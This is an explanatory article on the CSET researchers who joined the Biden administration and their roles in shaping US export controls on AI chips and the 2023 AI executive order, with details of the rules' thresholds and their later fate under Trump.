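# CSET alumni who shaped Biden administration AI and technology policy

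## Who moved from CSET into the Biden administration?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., that studies what artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies mean for national and international security. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in January 2019. Between 2021 and 2025 several of its researchers joined President Joe Biden's administration, mostly on the White House staff, where they worked on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China. The best known are Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tantum "Teddy" Collins and Andrew Imbrie. Their ranks differed widely. Imbrie's published biographies list a diplomatic post but no White House one.

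### Why Matheny founded CSET

Matheny ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) from 2015 to 2018. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he traced the idea for CSET to his time as an official, when he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare to defend against. He usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, sometimes because there was no time and sometimes because the technologists and analysts did not work near each other. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked, and he put its offices next to the Capitol so that its staff could deal with lawmakers directly.

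Matheny chose AI as CSET's subject for its first two years because policymakers wanted more analysis of it than think tanks could supply. One stream of research compared countries' strength in AI by measuring investment, publications, data and hardware. Another covered talent and know-how, including how to design trade and workforce policy and protect information from theft. The rest concerned AI's effects on other strategic technologies, such as cyber operations. At the time, Matheny thought the press exaggerated what current AI systems could do, and he worried more about how easily they broke.

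Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded CSET's launch with $55 million over five years. Its public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists preparing staff, students and affiliates "for key roles within the policy community" among the goals. Movement into government was therefore part of the plan from the start. Only a small share of the staff made the move, though, as CSET had more than 50 full-time employees by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

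### The offices, and how staff can join them on loan

Three offices recur in these careers. The National Security Council (NSC) staff advises the president on security and foreign policy and coordinates that policy across agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, and had a national security division under Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad.

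NSC and OSTP staff can propose a policy, argue for it and steer it through the agencies, but they cannot issue export regulations, as BIS can. None of the six has a BIS post in his published biographies. Khan came closest, as an adviser to the commerce secretary, who oversees BIS.

Some CSET staff went into government on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and state or local governments. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sets out the terms. The agency and the home institution sign a written agreement, which OPM does not have to approve. The person must have worked for the home institution for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.

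The agreement can provide for either a detail or an appointment. On a detail, the person remains an employee of the home institution for most purposes and stays under its leave system. If the agency assigns a set of ad hoc duties, the home institution keeps paying its usual salary. If the person fills an established federal position that pays more, the agency makes up the difference. An appointment makes the person a temporary federal employee. In both cases, the two institutions negotiate who bears the cost, and the agency may cover all, some or none of it. A CSET researcher on a detail would still be employed by Georgetown, and Georgetown and whoever funds the job there would cover anything the agency did not reimburse.

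Borrowed staff are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, so they may not, for example, take part in a matter in which their home institution has a financial interest. They may lead a project and assign work but may not discipline federal employees or write their annual ratings.

The biographies of Andrew Lohn and Will Hunt, two CSET researchers outside the best-known six, mention such agreements, but the biographies of the six do not.

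Much of the public information about these posts comes from short biographies that later employers and conference hosts published. These biographies are reliable for titles but not for dates, so some dates below are approximate.

| Name | Role at CSET | Government post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, NSC; deputy director for national security, OSTP | March 2021 – June 2022 |
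| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security, NSC | January 2021 – 2024 |
| | | Deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, NSC | 2024 – January 2025 |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security, NSC | From 2021 |
| | | Senior adviser, then counselor, to the commerce secretary | In post by December 2023 |
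| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow, later senior fellow | Director for technology and national security, NSC | 2021 – 2023 |
| | | White House special adviser for AI | June 2023 – January 2025 |
| Tantum Collins | Research fellow | Assistant director, OSTP | 2021 – 2023 (approximate) |
| | | Director for technology and national security, NSC | After a 2023–24 Harvard fellowship |
| Andrew Imbrie | Senior fellow | Senior adviser, US Mission to the United Nations | No published dates |
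| Andrew Lohn | Senior fellow | Director for emerging technology, NSC (IPA) | 2023 – 2024 |
| Will Hunt | Research analyst | Special adviser for policy, CHIPS Office, Commerce Department (IPA) | No published dates |

### The two senior appointments

Matheny was already a government insider when he set up CSET. He holds a doctorate in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University, and he worked at Oxford University, the World Bank and a biosecurity centre before IARPA. CSET's *Jason Matheny* also credits him with co-leading the national AI research plan that the White House released in 2016. He sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. At CSET he mainly hired the team and set its direction.

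Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that CSET announced his move to the White House on March 8, 2021. He became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the NSC, and deputy director for national security at OSTP. These positions placed him in both the office that coordinates security policy and the office that advises on science, but he had no agency to run or regulations to sign. He left in June 2022, before the first chip controls came out that October.

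Chhabra joined the NSC before him. The transition team named Chhabra senior director for technology and national security on January 8, 2021, twelve days before the inauguration (Biden-Harris Transition, *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members*, 2021). A senior director heads one of the NSC's directorates under the national security adviser, who was Jake Sullivan throughout Biden's term.

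Chhabra is a lawyer with degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard, and his two years at CSET were a short part of his career in security policy. He wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015 and worked on the NSC staff under President Obama from 2015 to 2017. He then directed a project on international order at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, before becoming a senior fellow at CSET from 2019 to 2021. These dates are from the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. With this experience, he would have been a plausible candidate for an NSC job even without CSET.

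Chhabra's portfolio was the broadest of the six. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he led the development of policy on export controls, inbound and outbound investment, data security and industrial strategy, and ran the diplomacy on these matters with Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union and others. Conference biographies tend to be generous, and "led" in an NSC job means coordinating the agencies that hold the legal powers. Still, he stayed for the full four years, and no one else in the group both served that long and reached that rank. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tarun Chhabra*, a speaker page for a 2024 event, still listed his original title, so his promotion to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator came late in the term. Matheny had held the same NSC titles in 2021.

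### The directors

Khan, Buchanan and Collins each served, at different times, as NSC director for technology and national security. NSC directors rank below senior directors and draft papers, chair working-level meetings and follow up with the agencies.

Khan had the most specialised background. He trained in physics at Wayne State University and in law at Ohio State, then spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer at a law firm and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard. At CSET he wrote about the semiconductor supply chain and where the United States and its allies could restrict China's access to it. This work fed into the later chip controls. *Saif Khan*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists his NSC subjects as semiconductors, AI and quantum information technology. It also lists a job outside the administration, as senior adviser to the House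 select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

By December 13, 2023, when he testified to a House committee, Saif Khan was at the Commerce Department. *Statement of Saif Khan* (2023) lists his title as senior adviser to the secretary for critical and emerging technologies. He later became counselor, and he served as the secretary's principal adviser and coordinator on AI policy. The testimony gives a fair idea of the scope of his work, which included the department's new AI Safety Institute, its surveys of AI developers, its planned rules for cloud computing providers and the export controls that BIS enforces. Khan coordinated and advised on these efforts, but the secretary and the bureaus held the legal authority.

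Buchanan was an academic who studied cyber operations. He earned his first degrees at Georgetown and a doctorate at King's College London, and published *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* in 2017. He was teaching at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service when he joined CSET's founding team as a faculty fellow, and he later became a senior fellow. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, he said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide who led in AI. He joined the White House in 2021 as an NSC director and stayed for all four years.

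Ben Buchanan became White House special adviser for AI in June 2023 and held the post until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). His job was to coordinate the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. The job moved him from pure security policy to working with the White House chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side, where, he told ChinaTalk, he had more control.

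In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), the podcast host pressed Buchanan on whether companies would have to disclose the sources of their training data. He answered that the government had no legal authority to make them tell the public. The administration could demand safety-test results under the Defense Production Act, but he pointed out that this power belonged to BIS.

Collins's route is the hardest to reconstruct. He studied at Yale and, as a Marshall Scholar (as were Chhabra and Buchanan), at Cambridge and the London School of Economics. He co-wrote *Team of Teams*, a bestseller on military organisation, with the retired general Stanley McChrystal. CSET's *Tantum Collins* lists his research fellowship alongside a job as principal for research and strategy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Matheny mentioned someone who had held that title among his first hires in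 2019, so Collins was probably at CSET from the start.

Tantum Collins may not have gone straight from CSET to the White House. *Tantum Collins*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, lists DeepMind as his job before OSTP and doesn't mention CSET. At OSTP he was assistant director for technology strategy, working on AI and national security issues. Buchanan counts him among those who arrived in 2021. He then took a fellowship at Harvard for the 2023–24 academic year and returned to government as an NSC director handling AI issues, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*.

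### Imbrie, and the others around the group

Imbrie belongs to the same intellectual circle but held a different kind of government post. He had been a speechwriter and policy planner for Secretary of State John Kerry from 2013 to 2017, and had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. As a senior fellow at CSET, he wrote about alliances and how to measure leadership in AI, and co-wrote a study of the "arms race" metaphor that drew on more than 4,000 news articles. He and Buchanan co-wrote *The New Fire* (2022), a book on AI, war and democracy.

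After CSET, Imbrie became senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology policy to the US ambassador and deputy ambassador at the United Nations. The job carried no authority over export controls. Neither CSET's biography of him nor the Georgetown School of Foreign Service's *William Imbrie* lists any other post from the Biden years, so the biographies don't support accounts that put him in the White House with the others.

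Lohn and Hunt are the clearest cases of CSET staff on loan. Lohn, an engineer who worked on cybersecurity and AI, was the NSC's director for emerging technology in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Andrew Lohn* (2026). He served under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*, and later returned to the centre. Hunt, who studied the semiconductor workforce and supply chain, advised on policy in the Commerce Department office that subsidized domestic chip factories. CSET described him at the time as "on leave" from his research job. CSET's *Will Hunt* gives no dates, but his work in that office came after August 2022, when Biden signed the law that funded the subsidies. Hunt's biography also mentions the personnel act, and both men's biographies misname it the "Interdepartmental" Personnel Act.

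Buchanan listed Chhabra, Khan, Collins, Chris McGuire and himself as the small group that reached the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power mattered. McGuire came from the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from CSET. Matheny had been one of the commission's members and Imbrie one of its advisers, so CSET and the commission had people in common well before Biden took office.

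## How did their research become export controls on AI chips?

Between December 2019 and January 2021, Khan, Chhabra, Imbrie and Buchanan published papers and essays on how the United States and its allies could use their hold over the chip supply chain to limit China's AI. They concentrated on chipmaking equipment. Khan wanted Chinese companies to keep buying most of their finished chips from abroad. The Biden administration's October 2022 controls covered both chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips, and the restrictions on chips went well beyond what he had recommended.

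### The case for controlling the machines

Khan (2019) made the earliest version of the argument in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. Training a leading AI system could cost tens of millions of dollars on specialised chips and far more on ordinary ones, and no country could make the specialised kind alone. Khan identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon, as the stage of production where China depended most on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced photolithography machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next best kind.

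Khan estimated that without these machines and other US and Japanese tools, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips were at 16 nanometres or below, and smaller transistors make computing faster and cheaper. He also warned that controls could reduce the toolmakers' sales and provoke Chinese retaliation.

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a diplomatic proposal. Chhabra was one of the five authors, and the acknowledgements thank Matheny, Khan and Collins. The report proposed ten initiatives for cooperation on AI among democracies, one of which was to "exploit hardware chokepoints." It recommended that Washington coordinate export controls with the Netherlands and Japan so that China would stay dependent on imported AI chips.

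The aim was to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, so that those democracies could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) proposed that the allies stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines capable of 45 nanometres or below, which they already controlled but usually approved. Khan and Flynn estimated that this, with similar limits on other equipment, would cut China's share of world chip manufacturing capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted for quality. They still wanted democracies to sell China chips for peaceful commercial purposes, because otherwise Chinese factories would replace the imports.

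Khan still held this position in the month Biden took office. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), he recommended a presumption of denial for advanced equipment, materials and factory software. He wrote that chip controls should target dangerous uses such as military AI, codebreaking, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, and that the allies should "broadly permit" other chip exports. He also advised Washington to avoid acting alone where another country could supply the same goods. But his list of options included controls on chips that foreign factories make with US equipment or software, which is close to the mechanism the administration later used.

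Khan also proposed financial incentives for chip factories in the United States. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the domestic industry, according to Steinfeld (2025). Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Chhabra and Khan deserved great credit for their work on the act.

### Why scaling laws mattered

Buchanan took the argument to a wider audience in August 2020 in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, and he thought policymakers had focused on the first two, where China did well. Compute had changed faster. OpenAI had calculated that the amount used to train top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The United States and its allies also had a structural advantage in compute. Buchanan raised the possibility of restricting chips or the equipment to make them, and thought restricting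 equipment was more promising. He warned that cutting off Western competition might help China build its own industry.

He told ChinaTalk that he was convinced by a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. A government could therefore expect, with some confidence, that whoever had the most compute could train the most capable systems. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this in practice in May 2020.

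Khan's first paper came out before either, so scaling laws did not start the argument about chips. But they made it more pressing, and they may explain why the aim moved from keeping China dependent to cutting it off. Controlling dangerous uses requires officials to tell a military project from a commercial one. If capability comes mainly from scale, a company that trains a large commercial model is also building something an army could use. Buchanan, however, said that the case for the controls did not depend on believing in human-level AI, and that the uses the administration cited, such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, were reason enough.

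### The decision inside government

The first Trump administration had already tested the legal tools. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist, but suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States were not US exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, later described the two administrations' policies as continuous.

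The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes what came next, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. During the presidential transition, the CSET group and Chris McGuire were told to start work on equipment controls. They then extended the plan to AI chips and added the foreign direct product rule, so that companies in other countries could not supply China instead.

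Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the group had taken the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

President Biden told his staff to be "surgical" about the controls. Four people recalled him telling them to "go for the jugular" on technology competition with China more generally. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, while Matheny was still at the White House. Buchanan remembered Matheny asking how many other opportunities like this one existed.

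The plan also influenced policy on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Jake Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022.

Talks with Japan and the Netherlands moved slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100, the most powerful AI chip yet. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, made the matter more urgent, though a former official denied that the controls were a response to the exercises. That month the administration told Nvidia it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

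On September 16 Sullivan publicly justified the policy by saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." This goal differed from the one in Khan's papers, which was to keep China buying. Buchanan said that he had always favoured the most aggressive version of the policy, but that Sullivan had to balance it against other concerns.

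The rule followed on October 7. Traditional export controls apply to particular goods, whatever the country, and governments agree on them jointly. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf, who had overseen export licensing under Obama, described the new controls as novel because they responded to strategic threats from specific countries.

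The United States had also acted alone, which Khan had advised against where other suppliers existed. Estevez called the move a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. It seems to have partly worked. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest residence, and both countries agreed by the end of the month to restrict their own exports. Their rules remained looser than the American ones, for example by allowing engineers to keep servicing machines in China.

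### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also covered sales for use in supercomputers and chip factories. By default, the bureau would deny licence applications to send AI chips and advanced equipment to China.

The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). Links matter because developers train large models on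 thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a version of the H100 with a link of 300. Nvidia could legally sell both in China for about a year.

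Administration officials disagreed over how to close this gap and debated the new threshold for months. In July, Fortune's *Semiconductor CEOs head to Washington to fight China chip sales restrictions* (2023) reported that the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia planned to visit Washington to argue against tighter rules. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. The White House and the other three agencies refused. But Raimondo supported extending the controls to the overseas facilities of Chinese companies, and later publicly warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day."

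In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the link-speed test, as the National Law Review explains. The A800's processing score of 4,992 was now enough to restrict it. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. The law firm Wiley says in its alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that this test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one.

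Chips below 4,800 could now need a licence as well. Export Compliance Daily lists the lower bands: a score of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. That was 32 points short of the first band, and its density was too low for the second. The 2022 rule would also have allowed it. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training but still useful for inference, which means running an already trained model. The Institute for Progress argued in *The H20 Problem* that the controls should also cover inference chips.

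In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment from anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers.

On January 13, 2025, BIS released the "AI diffusion" framework, a rule covering chip exports worldwide. Officials feared that China was obtaining chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. CNAS's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers: eighteen allies could import advanced chips fairly freely, most countries faced limits, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained effectively shut out. Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass."

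### Did the controls work?

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, wrote in Foreign Affairs that US companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. This gap does not by itself prove that the controls worked, because CSET researchers were already describing a large American lead in 2020. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez argued that the controls had helped preserve that lead. He said China cannot make comparable chips, partly because it cannot buy the right equipment. It has to link together a larger number of weaker chips, which costs more and uses more power.

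The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that startled investors in early 2025. Allen (2025) points out that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which required no licence for export to China before October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence against the 2022 link-speed test than against chip controls in general. Buchanan largely concedes this. He told ChinaTalk that with hindsight he would have used the 2023 density measure from the start, which would have covered the A800 and H800.

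He also regrets that the administration took until late 2024 to restrict high-bandwidth memory, and that it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over equipment when it could have imposed a blanket ban through the foreign direct product rule. The CSET papers had emphasized equipment most, but the equipment controls were the leakier part of the plan. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed to a chart showing that equipment exports doubled after the controls began. A person familiar with the toolmakers' lobbying told The Wire China that the companies had persuaded officials to write narrow rules and kept "a ton of business in China."

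China has therefore kept a small advanced chip industry, which Khan and Flynn had expected equipment controls to all but eliminate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than Chinese buyers wanted. This outcome is not a fair test of Khan and Flynn's forecast, because the allies never applied controls as broad as the two had proposed.

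Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that they "turbocharged" the country's drive for self-reliance, the danger Buchanan had raised in 2020. Estevez replied that Beijing had committed to self-sufficiency in 2015 and would have pursued it regardless. He is defending his own record, but the dates support his claim about Beijing's intention. They are weaker evidence that the controls didn't speed it up, since a Chinese company that can still buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to buy a worse domestic one.

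The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects mainly to the policy's breadth. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) accepts that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting them off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease." Nvidia's accounts give this argument limited support so far. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, but its sales there nearly tripled because demand for AI chips was growing everywhere. ITIF fears the loss of future customers, which can happen even while a company's sales rise.

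In December 2024 Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", although her department had written the export controls and she had pressed allies hard to match them. Estevez, who worked for her, took her to mean that controls only gain the United States time. Buchanan similarly says that a lead in compute is worth nothing if the country does not use that time.

Enforcement is another weakness. BIS had about 175 federal agents for the whole world, and Estevez did not think that was enough to stop smuggling. But he doubted that smugglers could supply as many chips as China needs. He worried more about Chinese companies renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which the rules allow.

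### What survives under Trump

The China controls of 2022 to 2024 were still the basis of US policy in 2026, but President Trump has allowed sales that Biden's officials would have refused. His administration first tightened the rules by requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, and AMD a similar chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. It has since allowed sales of the H200, which Estevez called "multiples better than the line that we had drawn."

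Trump has also talked about approving a weakened version of an even newer chip, the B300. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for the lower performance by buying more chips.

The Trump administration has, however, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. An August 2025 rule required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to ship tools to their own subsidiaries in China. In Congress, supporters of the Match Act want to apply the foreign direct product rule to this equipment, as Buchanan wishes the Biden administration had done in 2022. Estevez opposes the bill because it would take away Washington's room to negotiate with its allies.

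The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the January 2025 diffusion rule. Estevez maintains that the department only stopped enforcing the rule and that it is "still on the books." The restrictions on China come from the earlier rules and do not depend on the diffusion rule.

Trump's White House also closed the NSC technology directorate that Chhabra had run and replaced it with a team working on supply chains. By September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences.

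## What part did they play in the 2023 AI executive order and other AI policy?

Two of the alumni had documented connections to the AI executive order, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Buchanan coordinated AI policy at the White House under Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Matheny had left government to run RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that runs several research centres for federal agencies, and RAND staff gave the White House draft language for the order. There is much less evidence about the others, and most of it concerns events after the signing.

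### What the order required

The order covered immigration, workers' rights, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Section 4, on safety and security, is closest to the thinking behind the chip controls, because it used computing power as the test for which AI models the government needed to know about.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total. Six weeks before the signing, Jeff Alstott of RAND told senators that this was several times more than any AI system had used, so the rule was aimed at future models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The commerce secretary could change both thresholds.

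Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They also had to report who held a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how they protected the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways a model can fail or cause harm.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. Companies did not have to run such tests, but until the guidelines were written, they had to report the results of any they had run on certain dangers, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found software vulnerabilities or could copy itself.

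Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A president cannot create new regulatory powers by executive order, so Biden relied on existing laws. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to require the company reports. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for cloud computing, and told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. His stated reason was foreign hacking, but the cloud companies' reports would also have shown which customers were renting chips that export controls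 stopped them from buying.

Nothing in section 4 let officials block a model's release.

### Who drafted it

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on freedom-of-information documents, reports that before Matheny left the White House, he brought Buchanan in on loan from Georgetown and asked him to help develop the administration's AI policies. By October 2023, Buchanan had been special adviser for AI for about four months. He told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." His post put him in a better position than anyone else in the group to decide which outside suggestions went forward, though no public document shows which passages of the executive order he wrote.

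Politico reported on RAND's role in the executive order in December 2023. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Politico had found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Alstott held the title of senior information scientist and had worked with Matheny at both OSTP and the NSC before they joined RAND in 2022.

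Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, because initial recommendations can take the form of draft text.

Another RAND researcher, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the centre he ran at RAND had been directly involved in the order or known about it, and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do." He also pointed out that companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights months before his centre published its report on the subject. Nevo was speaking for his own small centre, so his answer does not contradict what Politico reported about Alstott.

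Cruz went further than Politico, claiming that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress. The recommendations appear in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), so readers can check them against the order.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on much larger clusters; planned customer checks only for foreign users of American cloud services |
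| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should have to protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to report their security measures |
| Independent assessors should examine these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report test results; gave no power to hold back a model |
| Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such provision |
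| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should have to check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage DNA sellers to screen customers |
| Sellers should have to screen synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Ordered a framework to encourage screening; recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy from sellers that followed it |

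Five of the six subjects appear in section 4, mostly in a weaker form. The difference in cluster size is large. The order's threshold equals the combined speed of about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Cruz's claim is therefore an overstatement.

The shared 10^26 figure is stronger evidence for Politico's account, but it doesn't show who proposed the number first. Work on the order was probably well advanced when Alstott testified, and he may have been repeating a figure he had already discussed with White House officials.

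RAND had also made some of its case openly. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) urged senators in March 2023 to consider tracking where AI hardware went and what its owners used it for. He also suggested watermarks for AI-generated text and more money for biosecurity. All of these concerns reappear in section 4 of the executive order.

Other parts of the order, such as the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, draw on OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was chiefly about discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge automated decisions. On this evidence, RAND staff helped draft section 4, and administration officials decided how much of their advice to keep. The evidence does not show that RAND wrote the whole order.

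Cruz also called section 4 a plan to control speech. The provisions closest to that description covered AI-generated content, and they mainly required a report and guidance on detecting and labelling it. The labels were for content that federal agencies published.

There is no comparable evidence that Khan, Chhabra or Collins helped draft the order. Collins appears to have been outside government at the time, on his Harvard fellowship. Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate and would normally have seen the national security provisions, but that is an inference from his job. Khan's documented role came afterwards at the Commerce Department, where he advised on developer surveys and cloud rules that came directly from section 4. The department also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and develop testing methods. Section 4 assigns NIST such tasks but does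 not mention an institute.

### Company promises, hiring and the 2024 memorandum

The promises Nevo mentioned date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models for security risks before release, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments had no legal force, but Section 4 made part of them enforceable by requiring companies to tell the government about their tests and security. Buchanan had become special adviser the month before, but it is unclear how much of the agreement he negotiated.

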